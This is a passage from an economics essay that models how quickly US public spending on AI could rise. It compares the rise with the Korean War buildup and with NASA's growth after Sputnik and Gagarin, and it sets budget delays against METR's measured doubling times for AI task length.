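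Some observers already treat this as a risk to private investment. Fitzgerald expects the four firms to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market." Davidson says regulation could delay the use of advanced AI for many years, but his growth rates do not account for this.

Governments' economies have come to depend on AI, which gives them a strong reason to hesitate before slowing it down. AI investment accounted for about a fifth of American economic growth over the year to the end of 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter. When the government reported rapid growth for the third quarter of 2026, Trump told reporters that the country was doing "unbelievably well." A president who takes credit for that growth is unlikely to want to stop the AI construction that contributes to it.

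Governments can also restrict a technology while funding it heavily. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on producing nuclear material, and the government went on to spend heavily on nuclear weapons. A government that judged AI too dangerous for private firms might do the same, and its budget would then have to replace private money as well as add to it. Public spending would rise more in this case than in any other, for reasons that have little to do with economic returns. The argument from past delays omits this case because it rests on the assumption that alarm about AI and spending on AI are opposites.

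### A rise to 1 percent of GDP

To see how much the choice of precedent matters, suppose that public AI spending in the United States starts at 0.05 percent of GDP and rises to 1 percent. The starting share is an assumption, not a measurement. Wachter and Wachter project a GDP of about $31.5 trillion for 2026, so spending would rise from $16 billion to $315 billion a year.

Each path takes the share of the total rise that Congress had completed in each year of the historical case and applies it to AI. In the first fiscal year after the invasion of South Korea, budget authority completed 81 percent of its rise. For AI that gives

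16 + 0.81 × (315 − 16) = $258 billion

Year 1 is the first fiscal year to begin after the trigger. Amounts are in billions of 2026 dollars, with GDP held constant. In the example, spending on each path stays at its peak once it gets there, because a government that wanted to stay at the front would have to keep replacing its equipment. Google, for instance, expects its servers to last about six years.

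| Year | Korean path, authority | Korean path, outlays | NASA path from Gagarin, authority | NASA path from Sputnik, authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 92 | 76 | 29 |
| 2 | 315 | 264 | 205 | 40 |
| 3 | 315 | 315 | 305 | 66 |
| 4 | 315 | 315 | 315 | 116 |
| 5 | 315 | 315 | 315 | 223 |
| 6 | 315 | 315 | 315 | 306 |
| 7 | 315 | 315 | 315 | 315 |

In the first two years, Congress would vote $573 billion on the Korean path, $281 billion on the path from Gagarin's flight and $69 billion on the path from Sputnik. The forecast that budgets reach most of their peak within about two years is right for the Korean path, roughly right for the Gagarin path and badly wrong for the Sputnik path. Budget authority would pass Berg and Ho's $244 billion in the first year on the Korean path and in the sixth year on the Sputnik path.

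The result does not depend much on the assumed starting share. Starting at 0.1 percent of GDP instead would raise the first-year figure from $258 billion to $261 billion on the Korean path, and from $29 billion to $44 billion on the Sputnik path. The totals may be slightly low, because the GDP projection uses growth of 3 percent a year in current dollars. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth in that quarter at an annual rate of 6.2 percent.

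This surge would equal 0.95 percentage points of GDP, much closer to NASA's 0.8 than to the Korean War's 9. It would still be conspicuous in dollars, since $315 billion is about a third of what the country spends on defense.

The Korean path would also require faster growth than either precedent achieved. Defense authority grew only three and a half times in the first year of the Korean buildup because it started from a large budget. If AI spending completed the same share of its total rise in the first year, it would grow sixteenfold. NASA's appropriations only about doubled in their fastest years of growth after 1960. A new AI office could probably not choose and supervise contracts worth $258 billion in its first year. But it could hand much of the work to companies that already build data centers, which makes rapid growth more plausible for AI than it was for rockets.

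If 2027 were year 1 of the Korean path and private investment grew as Wachter and Wachter estimate, public and private spending together would rise by about 75 percent in one year, from $771 billion to $1,348 billion. Davidson would have been surprised to see chip production grow by more than about 50 percent a year, even with the world trying its best to expand it. The two growth rates aren't directly comparable, since part of the money would go into buildings and power, but a surge this fast would probably lose much of its value to higher prices. NASA's slower path would give factories time to catch up.

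If the public budget grew at Davidson's rate of 22 percent a year, a twentyfold rise would take about fourteen years, twice as long as the rise after Sputnik. Davidson never meant the rate for this purpose, and it describes worldwide production, which starts from a much larger base. The difference still shows why a steady-growth model poorly describes a budget that changes through a few large votes.

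### Budget delays and the pace of AI

Two years is quick for a government, but AI changes a great deal in that time. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a system can complete in half of its attempts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that this task length has recently been doubling about every four months. In METR's longer record, from 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

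The number of doublings in a delay is

doublings = delay in months ÷ doubling time in months

so 1.5 years contains 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 doublings, and 7 years contains 21. The last two columns of the table show how many times longer the tasks would become.

| Delay | Historical example | Doublings at four months | Growth at four months | Growth at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | Regular budget request to first contract | 4 | 16 times | 5 times |
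| 1.5 years | Korea, peak authority | 4.5 | 23 times | 6 times |
| 3.7 years | NASA after Gagarin, peak authority | 11 | 2,200 times | 81 times |
| 7 years | NASA after Sputnik, peak authority, roughly | 21 | 2 million times | 4,100 times |

If AI systems could do two days of skilled work when the surge began, 4.5 doublings would bring them to about nine weeks. By the time an agency could sign a contract, the systems officials had described in a regular budget request would be four doublings out of date. This problem was much smaller in 1950, when a tank the Army requested in the spring was still worth having two years later. A legislature could reduce the problem by voting large sums with few conditions, as Congress did for some accounts in the Second World War, but it would give up some control.

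Davidson's simulations suggest a similar mismatch. In his median result, AI takes about three years to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. If a spending surge began at the start of that period, it would peak halfway through the period on the Korean path, or four years after the period ended if it followed the path of the surge after Sputnik. But his range is very wide, with a one in ten chance that the change takes less than a year and a one in ten chance that it takes more than twelve.

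The seven-year figures are not a forecast. Doubling two days 21 times gives about 17,000 years of work for one person, and nobody knows what it would mean for a system to complete such a task. METR already considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, because it has too few tasks that long.

AI's progress also depends on spending that cannot keep growing at its recent rate. If capital expenditure doubled every year from 2.4 percent of GDP, it would exceed all of US GDP within six years. Progress could slow well before that if investors pulled back or if chips and power ran short. It could also speed up, because AI systems can help with AI research. In Davidson's model, such automation makes the transition about two and a half times as fast.

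The historical delays are no more certain to hold, because AI's surge could last longer. Unlike in the past cases, legislatures may face a new trigger each year if AI systems gain an important new ability every few months. Each trigger could raise the level of spending that seems justified, as later commitments did after 2001. Public AI budgets could then respond to every event within months and still take a decade to peak.
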